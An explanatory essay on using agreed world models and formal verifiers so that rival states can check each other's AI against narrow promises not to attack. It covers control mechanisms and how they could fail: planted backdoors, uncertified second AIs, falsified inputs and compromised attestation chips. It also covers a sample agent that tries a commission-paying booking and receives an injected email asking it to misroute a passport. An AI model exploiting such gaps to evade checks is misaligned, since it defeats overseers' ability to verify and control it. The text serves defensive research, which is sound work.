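# Agreed World Models as a Reference for Verifying AI Behaviour Between Rival States

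## What is an agreed world model, and why might rival states want one?

An agreed world model is a mathematical description of what may happen after each action an AI system could take. Two or more parties accept it as the reference for judging whether that AI keeps a commitment. The parties might be a company and its regulator or, in the harder case, two rival states that each run powerful AI systems and worry about what the other's systems might do. If both states accepted the same model and a precise statement of the effects an AI must not cause, either could in principle check whether the other's AI would keep a narrow promise, such as not to attack, without understanding the AI's goals. No pair of states has adopted such a model for AI. The idea comes from a family of research proposals called guaranteed safe AI, whose proponents have only briefly mentioned using it between parties that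 distrust each other.

### Why a state cannot simply inspect its rival's AI

Arms control has mostly relied on things outsiders can measure. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (June 2026) gives the example of the SS-20, a Soviet missile banned by a treaty that allowed a similar one. Inspectors told the two apart by their neutron signatures. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on LessWrong, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah.

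A neural network gives off no such signal. Its behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numerical weights, which are set by training rather than by programmers, and nobody can yet tell from them what the system will pursue. For a military model, as Help Net Security notes, neither the weights nor the code shows whether it would escalate a conflict or follow a launch order that it should refuse. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into understandable parts, has not yet produced findings that the whole field accepts. So even if a state handed over its weights, which few would do, that would not prove its AI's intentions.

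A clean test record from a rival state would be weak evidence that its AI is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that defined the field, points out that testers can miss serious failures. It adds that someone could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. The paper calls this the extreme case, but it is close to the case that hostile states should plan for, because the state that trained the model has both the motive and the means to plant a backdoor.

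One response is to monitor the hardware instead. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes ways to verify international agreements on AI development using logs of what chips computed, patterns of power draw, and limits on the bandwidth between clusters. This evidence can show that a data centre did not carry out a forbidden training run, but it reveals little about what a permitted AI will do. If a state expects its rival to have powerful AI anyway, and mainly wants assurance that nobody will use that AI against the state's power grid, it needs a way to check the AI's behaviour.

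A narrow promise about behaviour also requires less disclosure. A government can promise that "this system will not disable your grid" without revealing what the system is for, whom it serves or how it works, which are the things it would most want to keep secret.

### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues build a safety guarantee from three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable and with what probability. A verifier is a procedure for establishing whether the AI, or an action it proposes, meets the specification relative to the model.

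One of their examples is a self-driving car. The world model covers the car's own parts, the road, the weather, the time of day and the other people in traffic. Some of this is ordinary physics, such as how many metres the car needs to stop at a given speed on wet asphalt. People are harder to predict, so the model can list what a pedestrian might do (walk on, stop, step off the kerb) without assigning each a probability. The specification is a set of rules, which might include a limit on the probability of hitting anyone. The verifier has to check the car's behaviour against these rules for every action on the list. If it succeeds, it shows that the driving system stays within the limit as long as the world behaves only in ways the model allows.

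That last condition can fail, so the design includes a runtime monitor, which watches for observations that should not occur according to the model. When it detects one, a simpler backup system takes over and brings the car to a safe state. Switching off the main controller without a backup would be dangerous, because the car could be moving at speed with nothing controlling it.

The verifier can produce a certificate, which is a proof or bound that another party can check with a small trusted program, however hard it was to find. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such a checker would need a few hundred lines of human-written code. Anyone who trusts that code can accept the result without following the proof or trusting its source. Even a powerful AI that nobody trusts could find the proof, because the checker would reject a faulty one.

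The arrangement appeals to rivals largely because the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the driving network, and because the model needs only enough detail to express the specification and to trace the ways the AI could violate it. But people now have to read and believe the model and the specification instead of understanding the AI.

### Promises about outputs and promises about effects

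Some promises can be verified without a world model. Suppose the car's maker promises that the software will send the command to brake whenever the camera image falls within a certain set. In principle, a verifier can check this by examining the software alone, because the promise is only about inputs and outputs. But if the maker promises that the car will not hit anyone, the verifier must also consider conditions outside the software, such as the state of the brakes, ice on the road, or a child behind a parked van.

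*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the research thesis behind a British government programme, makes the same distinction. Specifications over inputs and outputs are enough for some worthwhile properties, such as adversarial robustness, which means that small malicious changes to an input do not disrupt the system. But any kind of physical safety first requires a mathematical model of the environment in which the system will operate.

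A promise not to attack concerns an AI's effects on the physical world. Suppose an AI sends a command to open a circuit breaker in an electrical substation. This may be routine maintenance if the substation belongs to the AI's own operator, but the same bytes could also be sent to a substation across the border that feeds a hospital, which may be an act of war. A state could instead make a promise about outputs, for instance that its AI will never send traffic to a listed set of addresses. Its rival would find this far easier to check, but the AI could keep the promise and still reach the substation through a contractor's network in a third country.

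So the check needs a model, accepted by both states, that links what the AI does to what happens afterwards. A certificate shows that an AI meets a specification, assuming some description of the world is true. A government learns almost nothing from that proof if it thinks the description is false or suspects that its rival wrote a gap into it to gain an advantage.

### What the proposers claim for parties who distrust each other

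Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed safe AI can help with coordination because it can produce certificates, with minimal trust among the parties, showing that a system conforms to specifications they can all audit. They describe verification under low trust as critical to coordination among many actors, and say this is well known to scholars of international relations. As precedent, they cite several nuclear treaties that they say succeeded largely because each party could verify that the others were not turning their nuclear activities to military purposes.

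The comparison shows that states which distrust each other will sign agreements they can check, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept this particular check. A neutron detector measures the object in dispute, and two physicists from hostile countries can calibrate it against the same source, whereas a certificate reports a deduction from premises. The passage mentions specifications open to all parties but not the world model, which contains every premise about how the world behaves. Elsewhere, the paper treats this openness as an advantage, since a developer who must state every assumption gives regulators and the public something definite to challenge. A rival state could challenge those assumptions too, but would have less reason to do so in good faith.

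Dalrymple went further in the programme thesis, in a passage about intellectual property. The thesis required the modelling languages, tools and proof checker to be open source, partly to speed adoption and partly because, in the "ultimate vision", they would become the platform for a "global assurance mechanism". Many actors would use it to verify certificates from each other's AI systems, proving compliance with internationally agreed norms, and a patchwork of proprietary rights would hinder this. The machine-learning work was to stay in a secure facility, with most inventions kept as trade secrets. That division would suit rivals quite well, because they would share the modelling language and the proof checker but keep to themselves the AI and the methods that found the proofs.

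The thesis proposed starting with less ambitious partnerships, through joint workshops and research visits with "ATAS-exempt countries", whose nationals can do sensitive research in Britain without security vetting. These countries include the United States and Japan but not China or Russia.

A state could also prove a harmless system safe and then run a different one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which develops an idea of Dalrymple's, proposes a partial solution in which AI chips sit in tamper-proof enclosures, each with an added processor that can confirm what the chip has run without exposing secrets. According to a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), states would also have to use non-technical means to build international trust in the chips themselves. An agreed model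 would therefore complement hardware verification. The hardware would show which system is running, and the certificate would show what that system can do according to the model.

### From one shared AI to a toolkit for cyber defence

The proposal has changed several times. Dalrymple set out an early draft in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published in December 2022 under his online name, davidad. AI services would help people write a scientific model of the world that humans could fully understand. Stakeholders would express what they wanted in the language of that model, and a verified model checker would bound the behaviour of any plan before anyone carried it out.

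Many of the draft's mechanisms dealt with disagreement. A version-control system would record which stakeholders had reviewed each piece of the model, where they deferred to one another and where they agreed to disagree. A "bargaining solver" would choose a plan that could not be improved for one stakeholder without making another worse off, and the stakeholders would then decide collectively, perhaps by a weighted vote, whether to deploy the result. This is the closest the early literature comes to a procedure for agreeing on a model. But the draft assumed a coalition that would jointly govern one AI system. An arrangement in which two states keep separate systems and check each other's is much closer to the assurance platform of the 2024 thesis.

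The thesis first appeared in February 2024 and the position paper followed that spring. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million and put Dalrymple in charge. The programme's central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and let it operate only within agreed limits. The planned demonstrations were civilian: balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and running clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade developers and governments worldwide that it was feasible to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

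In November 2025 the programme changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He had planned to fund a dedicated team to train AI for modelling and proof, but now thought that general-purpose models would soon gain many of those abilities anyway. ARIA dropped the competition for that team shortly before applications closed and worked on broadening the toolkit instead.

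Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She confirmed that £18 million had moved from machine learning to tooling and added, as a second reason for the change, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient. By November 2026, it was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Their aims range from containing AI agents to securing the code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

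Ammann's judgement deserves some weight, because it comes from people with every reason to hope for the opposite. Others close to the idea had reached a similar view. In a comment under *Davidad's bold plan for alignment*, an explainer of the 2022 draft, one of them wrote about two years later that international coordination was "an even bigger bottleneck than I thought". But Ammann's judgement is a half-sentence forecast about the politics and timing of a worldwide consensus on how to deploy powerful AI. Two states that wanted one narrow promise from each other would need much less agreement.

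The new thesis still includes the problem of carrying proofs from one party to another. Ammann observes that a proof's usefulness is limited by who is willing to act on it, and that a party who did not produce it needs good reason to believe it is about the system in question. The examples are a regulator and a vendor, and two engineering teams. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to audit.

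Making proofs easier to produce will not by itself make an agreed model useful to rivals. It is unclear whether two hostile governments could accept one description of the world that is detailed enough to tell an attack from an accident and open enough for both to examine. Even if they did, they might argue about the model instead of settling their disputes about each other's AI.

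## How is an AI's action checked against the model?

The verifier scores an AI system, or a single action it proposes, with a number or a range. The AI passes if the score falls within a limit the parties have accepted. This result is about mathematical objects, so a rival state also needs reason to believe it applies to a machine in another country.

### The formal definition

In an appendix to their position paper, Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system using three sets and four functions. The sets are A, the actions the AI can take; S, the states the world can be in; and O, the observations the AI can receive. For an AI that defends a computer network, an action might be a command to a router, a state would include which machines are running and who depends on them, and an observation might be a line in a traffic log. States and observations are separate because the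 AI never sees the whole state of the world.

The AI itself appears as a policy, π:

π : (O × A)⋆ × O → Δ(A)

The star means "any number of repetitions", so the left-hand side is a history of any length that alternates between observations and actions, starting with an observation and ending with the latest one. Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over actions. A policy therefore takes everything the AI has seen and done and assigns a probability to each possible next action. Any program that does this is a policy, whether it is a neural network with a trillion weights or a ten-line script. The definition has no term for goals or reasoning, so the check can do without them.

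The world model, m, describes what happens next:

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

The innermost part of the right-hand side, O × S, pairs what the AI will observe next with the state the world will be in. Δ makes this a probability distribution over such pairs, and P makes it a set of distributions. If the modellers can give an exact figure for every probability, the set has one member. If they know only that a backup generator fails to start between 5% and 20% of the time, the model returns every distribution in that range, and this set is called a credal set. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to err on the side of caution by covering every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allowing for more than can really happen.

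The specification, ψ, scores a policy against a model:

ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]

Π is the set of all policies and M is the set of all world models. The definition does not specify what the score between 0 and 1 means. For a promise not to attack, a natural choice is the highest probability of an attack under any distribution the model allows. The model is one of the inputs, so the same AI can get different scores under different models.

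The verifier, V, computes or estimates that score:

V : Π × M → P([0, 1])

The check returns a set of values because computing the exact score may take too much computation. For example, it might establish only that the score lies between 0.002 and 0.006. If the permissible set is everything below 0.01, the AI passes.

The definition also allows verifiers that never finish but keep improving their estimate, and verifiers that rely on random sampling. Both are better suited to a company testing its own product than to rival states. An estimate that will be right eventually is of little use to a government that has to decide today, and a dishonest prover could repeat a random test until it came out well. To prevent such repetition, Dalrymple suggested in a revision of the ARIA thesis that the certificate record the whole run of the sampling algorithm, and that the checker confirm that its random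 numbers came from a public source that anyone can verify.

The guarantee applies to the whole package ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩. Retraining the network produces a new policy, which needs a new certificate, so a state that updates its AI every week would have to find a new proof each time.

### How a short certificate can cover a long future

A policy can face infinitely many histories, so no verifier can test them all. Dalrymple listed several kinds of certificate that make this unnecessary, including barrier certificates and supermartingales. For both, the prover supplies a function that gives every state of the world a danger score.

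Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of ever causing an attack. For a supermartingale, the checker confirms that the score is never negative, starts at 0.01 or less, and is at least 1 in every state that counts as an attack. It then confirms that the AI's next step does not raise the score on average, whichever of the model's distributions is right. By a standard theorem of probability, a non-negative quantity that starts at 0.01 or less and never rises on average has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 1.

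Facts about single steps therefore bound the entire future. The checker only has to confirm the inequalities, however long it took to find a suitable function.

### ARIA's sample specification

The ARIA thesis by Dalrymple includes one specification written out as a formula. It limits the probability that the AI harms someone:

E over ω ∼ Ω of ( ∃v : V, Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

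Some letters change meaning here. V is now the set of people who might come to harm, and S is an empty slot in the model for whatever system is in control. The symbol ω stands for one complete set of outcomes for everything the model leaves to chance: the weather, equipment faults, and what each person decides to do.

The formula compares two runs of the model with the same ω, one with the AI in the slot and one with a system that does nothing. It counts that ω against the AI if at least one person comes to harm in the AI's run but not in the do-nothing run. E averages over all possible ω, which gives a probability that must stay below 1 in 10,000.

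Using the do-nothing run as the baseline keeps the AI from being blamed for harm that would have happened anyway, such as an injury in a storm that no controller could have prevented. The check also compares the two runs person by person, which is stricter than comparing overall rates. For example, an AI might reroute electricity during storms. Out of 10,000 storms, it saves someone from harm in 50, but in 2 it cuts off a person on a home ventilator who would otherwise have been fine. The AI prevents far more harm than it causes, yet it fails because 2 in 10,000 is over the limit. States would probably want this strictness in a treaty, since State B is unlikely to accept losing one hospital on the grounds that State A's AI saved another.

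Statistics can show how often people come to harm with and without the AI, but evaluating the formula also requires knowing what would have happened to the same person in the same circumstances if the AI had stayed idle. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the answer must come from the causal structure that the modellers wrote down. Dalrymple expected such counterfactual questions to need an extended specification language, beyond the one used for the model. Ammann nevertheless kept the do-nothing comparison as an example in the 2026 thesis.

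A promise between rivals would need a predicate such as "attack" in place of "Harmed", and defining that predicate is itself a problem.

### A fictional case: the relay server

Suppose State A and State B have agreed that neither will let its AI attack the other. For this example, an attack means causing an essential service in the other state to fail for over an hour, and no action may carry more than a 1% risk of causing such a failure. All the figures are fictional.

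State A runs an AI agent that defends its government networks. The agent detects an intrusion relayed through a server in State B. It can disable the server or block the traffic at State A's gateway.

The verifier first checks disabling the server. State A's model gives a 2% chance that the server also supports an essential service, such as a hospital's booking system. If it does, the chance that no backup takes over within an hour is between 5% and 20%. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1% to 0.4%, and the verifier uses the worst case, 0.4%. It also runs the do-nothing baseline, in which the service stays up, so the whole 0.4% counts against the agent. The action passes because this is below the 1% limit.

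Blocking the traffic at the gateway also passes. Its risk is 0%, because State A's model contains no route by which this could interrupt an essential service in State B.

The agent may now choose either action, because the specification sets an upper limit but doesn't rank the actions within it. The agent can therefore disable the server even though a harmless alternative is available. If State B wants the harmless option to take priority, the specification has to require it.

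A limit per action also lets risk build up. If the agent disables one such server after another, each with an independent 0.4% risk, the chance of at least one attack passes 50% at the 173rd. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues avoids this by scoring a whole policy, but the verifier must then account for everything the agent might do. A running budget is simpler. With a limit of 1% a year, the agent could disable two of these servers, for a total of 0.8%, but not a third. The chance of at least one attack is never higher than the sum of the individual risks, even if they are not independent.

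Checking actions one at a time can also save computation. Dalrymple noted that a verifier fast enough to run in real time can help when proving every case in advance would take an exponential amount of computation. But the verifier then becomes part of the running system, and State B has to trust that it is always there.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

The nearest working design comes from commerce. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) presents a system in which an AI agent must prove that each action respects a signed agreement before it can take that action. The paper describes the system as a development of guaranteed safe AI for agents that act through software tools.

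In the running example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, which works for the agency. Both parties sign a contract whose clauses must hold at every instant: the agent may commit at most €2,000, it may send the passport only to the consulate, and it may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from an AI model and prompt that both parties fixed at signing.

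The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which also holds the passport and a €300 payment for the agency. The agent can reach the outside world only by calling the contract's tools, and each call must come with a proof. In the sample session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating, gets a 5, asks again and gets the same recorded 5. Later, the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to a false address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock only checks whether the proof is correct, so it does not need to detect the bribe or the trick.

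Each tool has its own small world model. This is a relation D(i, s, s′), which holds if a call with input i, starting in state s, could put the system in state s′ at any moment before it ends. The clauses together form a condition C. For a call to go ahead, the agent must prove that

for every s′, D(i, s, s′) implies C(s′)

and it must prove this for every compliant starting state that it cannot rule out from what it sees. If some hidden fact could make the call break a clause, the proof has to deal with that possibility.

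Rivals would care a great deal about two details. First, the Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one. Second, the agent must show that the model contains at least one possible outcome for the call. Without this requirement, the statement would be automatically true if the model contained no outcomes for the call, and the call would be permitted because of a gap in the model.

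The world may change while the agent is looking for a proof, so the Airlock keeps running a control routine that holds the contract within its clauses or, if necessary, ends it. The proof must still be valid after a stated number of these control steps, and it expires if the agent takes longer.

Ciliberto and colleagues use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, to check the proof for each call. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks logical steps, accepts or rejects the proof. The researchers have also written the theory of the system in Lean, and their code repository links the checked proofs to the results in the paper. The central theorem is that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The theorem also covers malicious agents, because it does not depend on the agent's intentions.

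The design would treat State A's agent more strictly than the 1% limit does, because the design's tool models list possible states without giving them probabilities. If a clause forbids the agent from causing an essential service in State B to fail for over an hour, the agent may never disable the relay server, since such a failure is possible, however unlikely. It may still block the traffic at the gateway.

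The states could restore the 1% limit by copying the hotel ratings. They would agree on a procedure for estimating the risk of each action, and a clause would require the recorded total to stay within a budget. But the proof would show only that the recorded numbers stay within the budget. Whether 0.4% was a sensible estimate would depend entirely on the agreed procedure.

### What the contract's guarantee assumes

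The full guarantee is that the world stays safe whatever agent is running, and it depends on seven assumptions. The table applies each assumption to State A's network-defence agent.

| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | If the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | A tool's model includes every state that a real call can produce | Disabling the server overloads a neighbouring machine that the model leaves out |
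| Initialisation and control | The contract starts in a compliant state, and the control routine keeps it in one | The control routine automatically renews a block that has begun to cut off a hospital |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock follows its published procedure | Someone changes the target address after the checker has accepted the proof |
| Fidelity | The records remain a true description of the world | A clinic moves its bookings to the server after State A has recorded it as unused |
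| Adequacy | If the records are true and comply with the clauses, the world is safe | The agent causes a 50-minute failure every day, which State B considers an attack |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has a second network connection |

Coverage and fidelity together mean that the tool models are faithful. Adequacy means that compliance in the model is enough for safety in the world. Ciliberto and colleagues write adequacy as an implication: if a record s truly describes a world w, and s satisfies the clauses, then w is safe. Once the parties have fixed the terms, they can sometimes prove this. In a payment system, for example, actual spending cannot exceed the recorded commitments, and the commitments cannot exceed the budget, so spending stays within the budget. But no proof can show that the formal definition of "safe" is what the parties meant, and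 an agent that acts at the limit of what the clauses allow is likely to find cases where the definition differs from what they meant.

In business, the parties can divide responsibility for assumptions they cannot prove. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording, for each assumption, whether the parties have proved it, made a named party responsible for it, reduced the risk through testing or monitoring, or simply accepted it. For example, a payment provider can promise to respect spending limits and take responsibility for any failure.

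It is hard to see who would play that role for State A's agent. State B and its companies employ the people who know best whether a server there supports a hospital. Compensation is also a weaker remedy when the failure may have killed people or started a war.

The design also covers only one agent under one contract, and the paper does not test whether agents can find realistic proofs in time or with reasonable resources. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that credible commitments can make threats more credible. A state that can bind its AI to restraint might bind it to retaliation in a similar way.

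### Connecting the certificate to the running system

Suppose State A gives State B a valid certificate for its network-defence AI. The certificate applies to a mathematical function, but State B is worried about how a machine will behave.

The first gap is between the function and the software. A program may round numbers differently from the mathematics, or contain a bug. Dalrymple listed a tool to close this gap as a stretch goal of the programme. It would compile a verified network into a package with high assurance of computing exactly the function in the proof.

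The next step is to check that the computer is running the expected software, which is usually done by remote attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the processor. When a program starts, the processor computes a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with the key. Someone far away can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they expected.

The Airlock uses this method, and its guarantee holds for any agent. The parties therefore need to attest only the Airlock, whose software is open, and not the AI inside it. State A could retrain its AI every week and keep the weights secret without asking State B to accept a new certificate for the network. This is probably the most useful part of the design for rival states to adopt.

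But an attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. Anyone who extracts the signing key, or who made the chip and kept a copy of the key, can sign a false statement. Two companies may be content to trust the same chipmaker, but State B would be relying on a chip in a building that State A controls.

Aarne and Petrie consider how rival blocs could trust such hardware. Each bloc could make its own security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. The device would still need a tamper-proof enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. Suspicion of shared standards has some basis, since people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption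 standards.

Aarne and Petrie also propose taking one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. Sampling works much less well for checking a promise not to attack because, as they note, even a few compromised chips would be enough to break rules about how a state uses its AI, as opposed to how it trains it. With ten compromised devices, the same sampling rate gives only about a 1% chance of detection. Their other safeguards would help. These include inspectors at the factory and random allocation, which would stop State A from counting on receiving the devices it had tampered with. The enclosure remains a weak point because physical defences are much harder to verify formally than software or chip logic, so engineers can test it but cannot prove it secure.

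States could rely less on hardware by using zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true. State A could publish a fingerprint of its weights, prove that the network with that fingerprint meets the specification, and later prove that a particular command came from the same network, all without disclosing the weights. Ammann names zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing, which protects data inside a processor while it is in use, as relevant to this problem. She says that adapting them to the problem's scale needs further work. A zero-knowledge proof can also establish only that a computation took place, not that its result is what reached the router.

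None of these methods ensures that the AI receives true information. State A's operators could label a hospital's server as an intrusion relay, and the certified agent would disable it with a valid proof. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own design, where authenticating a message shows who sent it but not that its contents are right. In the travel contract, the important facts come from hotels and a consulate, which do not belong to the agency, but State A's agent would get nearly all its observations through State A's own equipment. State B would need an independent source of data, such as sensors it controls or logs that both states sign.

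State A could also run a second, uncertified AI. Aarne and Petrie expect that even a comprehensive monitoring system would probably miss small amounts of computing power, and a cyberattack may not need much. A certificate can therefore support a promise that the certified system will not attack, but not a promise that State A will never attack with AI. State B would be better protected against an accident or a misjudgement by the certified system than against a deliberate attack by State A.

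## Can "attack" be written in a form a proof checker can use?

A proof checker can work with any condition that is either true or false in the world model, such as "State A's AI sends a command to a machine on this list". "State A's AI attacks State B" becomes such a condition only after the two states settle several points on which lawyers and philosophers still disagree. They could probably settle enough of these points to write a useful promise, but it would cover less than most people mean by "attack".

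### What the predicate has to settle

Suppose State A's AI switches off a pumping station in State B, and a town has no water for a day. Before a checker can count this as an attack, the definition has to fix eight things:

- The act: whether one command is enough, or only a whole operation counts.
- The effects: whether a day without water is enough, or someone has to fall ill.
- Causation: whether State A's AI is responsible if the town would have kept its water but for a broken backup pump.
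- The baseline: what the checker compares the day with, such as a day on which the AI did nothing.
- Consent: whether State B had allowed a company from State A to run the station and stop it for repairs.
- Intent: whether it matters that the AI was trying to do something else.
- Attribution: whether the act is State A's if a private contractor runs the AI.
- Earlier attacks: whether State A was answering something that State B did first.

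With intent left out, the rest fits into an extended version of ARIA's sample formula:

Attack(a, ω) = Ours(a) ∧ ¬Consent(a) ∧ ¬Answer(a) ∧ ∃v : ( Loss(v, a, ω) ∧ ¬Loss(v, b, ω) )

Here a is what the AI does, b is the baseline, v is any person or service that State B wants to protect, and ω is again everything the model leaves to chance. The formula is easy to write because every hard decision is in how its terms are defined.

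Consent is the simplest to formalise, because the checker can look up a signed record of it. Attribution is also manageable for systems that the state runs. According to *Scenario 23*, a legal exercise from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, the acts of a state's organs count as the state's own even when they exceed their authority or break instructions. The same rule would presumably cover a military AI that disobeyed its orders.

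Attacks made through private groups are harder to define. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice found that arming and training the contras, an armed group fighting Nicaragua's government, was a use of force by the United States, but that merely funding them was not. It did not treat the contras' own acts as American, because the evidence did not show that the United States controlled them closely enough. A predicate would therefore need separate rules for an AI that gives a hacking group tools and an AI that only pays the group.

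The word "answer" makes the definition refer to itself, because an act counts as an answer only if the earlier act was an attack. A checker can handle this by working backwards to an agreed starting date, but the states must then agree on what had already happened by that date. They would also need a time limit for answering and a way to measure whether the answer is proportionate. The United States told the Court that it was defending El Salvador against Nicaragua, which it accused of arming rebels there. The Court replied that supplying arms was not an armed attack, and that the American measures began months after El Salvador had beaten back the rebels' main offensive. Two rivals with old grievances might do better to drop the clause, forbid their AIs to retaliate at all, and leave retaliation to people.

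### Harm as a causal comparison

The losses, the causation and the baseline are all parts of what philosophers call the problem of defining harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a formal definition. The 2024 position paper on guaranteed safe AI, which Halpern co-wrote, summarises this definition in an appendix as a possible building block for specifications.

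The definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Anyone can change one variable in the model and work out what follows. Beckers and colleagues add a utility u between 0 and 1 for each outcome, which measures how good it is for the person affected, and a default utility d, which is the level that this person could normally expect. An action x that leads to outcome o harms someone if two conditions hold:

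H1: u(o) < d

H2: there is an alternative action x′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some outcome o′, and u(o) < u(o′)

In words, the person ends up below the default, and an alternative would have been better. In simple cases, o′ is what would have happened if the AI had chosen x′.

Without H1, every withheld favour would be a harm. In one of the paper's examples, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say Batman harmed him. Without H2, a surgeon who gives an incurable patient temporary relief would count as harming the patient, because the patient is still worse off than a healthy person.

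### One case, two verdicts

Suppose State A's satellites have broadcast a free time signal for fifteen years, and State B's phone networks rely on it to stay synchronised. The AI that runs the satellites then stops the broadcast over State B to save power, and the phones fail for two days. State B's utility is 0.9 with the signal and 0.4 without it.

H2 holds, because State A could have kept broadcasting and 0.4 is less than 0.9. H1 depends on the default, d, which can differ even when the facts, equations and utilities are the same. If State B could expect the signal to continue, d is 0.9 and the AI has harmed State B. If State B could expect only what it would have had without State A's generosity, d is 0.4 and there is no harm, because 0.4 is not below d.

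ARIA's do-nothing baseline involves the same choice, but less visibly. Cutting State B off counts as an attack if the transmitter runs until someone stops it, because the broadcast would continue if the AI did nothing. But it can never count as an attack if the AI has to send the signal afresh each day, because doing nothing then means silence.

Beckers and colleagues use tipping to show how much custom matters. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, a customer who leaves no tip plausibly harms the waiter, but in a European country where nobody expects a tip, the customer does not. They offer no general method for choosing a default and regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows exactly where two people disagree. Rival states would know that the default is the number to negotiate, but they could not rely on custom or the mathematics to set it.

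A treaty can supply the default, as it did in *Nicaragua*. The United States had stopped its economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and later imposed a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice found that none of this broke the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, since a state may normally stop trading when it likes. But the two countries had a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, which either could end with a year's written notice. The United States gave notice and imposed the embargo on the same day, and the Court held that the embargo breached the treaty but the sugar cut and the end of aid did not.

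Two states could copy this arrangement directly by listing the services each expects from the other, with a notice period for each service. The default for the time signal would then be 0.9 until the notice period ran out and 0.4 afterwards. Any service missing from the list would have no protection, so each state would need to know which services it depends on before signing.

### When the loss would have happened anyway

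ARIA's formula compares a run of the model in which an AI acts with a run in which it does nothing, and a state could exploit that. Suppose State A has two AIs. One shuts down a substation in State B, and the other stands ready to do so if the first does not. If the first AI does nothing, the second one acts and the substation still fails. The loss occurs in both runs, so the formula does not count it against the first AI. The second AI also passes, because it never acted.

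Beckers and colleagues close this gap by letting the modeller hold some facts fixed at their actual values. The second AI did not touch the substation. With that held fixed, the substation keeps working if the first AI does nothing, so the first AI caused the failure. States that prefer the simpler formula could instead use a baseline in which all of State A's AIs are idle.

The list of alternatives is also open to dispute. In another of the paper's examples, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car and injures its driver, Bob. Beckers and colleagues call a harm "strict" only if the alternative would not have turned out worse. The manufacturer's model has two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing. Doing nothing would have injured Bob more badly, so the harm is not strict. Bob's model adds a third option, in which the car alerts him and he steers round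 the obstacle, so the harm is strict. Two states with a shared power line could have the same argument. State A's AI might cut the line, which blacks out a region of State B but stops a failure that would have blacked out both countries. State B could reply that the AI should have cut off customers in State A instead.

Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares the AI's choice with a default action instead of a default utility. It objects that the default-utility definition gives false positives, where an action causes a bad outcome but no one would call it a harm. Beckers and colleagues reply that a default action excuses too much. If a doctor prescribes what the guidelines recommend and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the doctor took the default action, so under the default-action definition there was no harm. That definition would suit the state that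 operates the AI, because an AI that followed an agreed protocol could never commit an attack, while a default utility would suit the state that might lose its electricity.

Model size is a further obstacle, because deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect to avoid the problem because their models will have few variables, but a model of another country's infrastructure would have very many. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition an appealing starting point but concede that using it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

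### What the law counts as an attack

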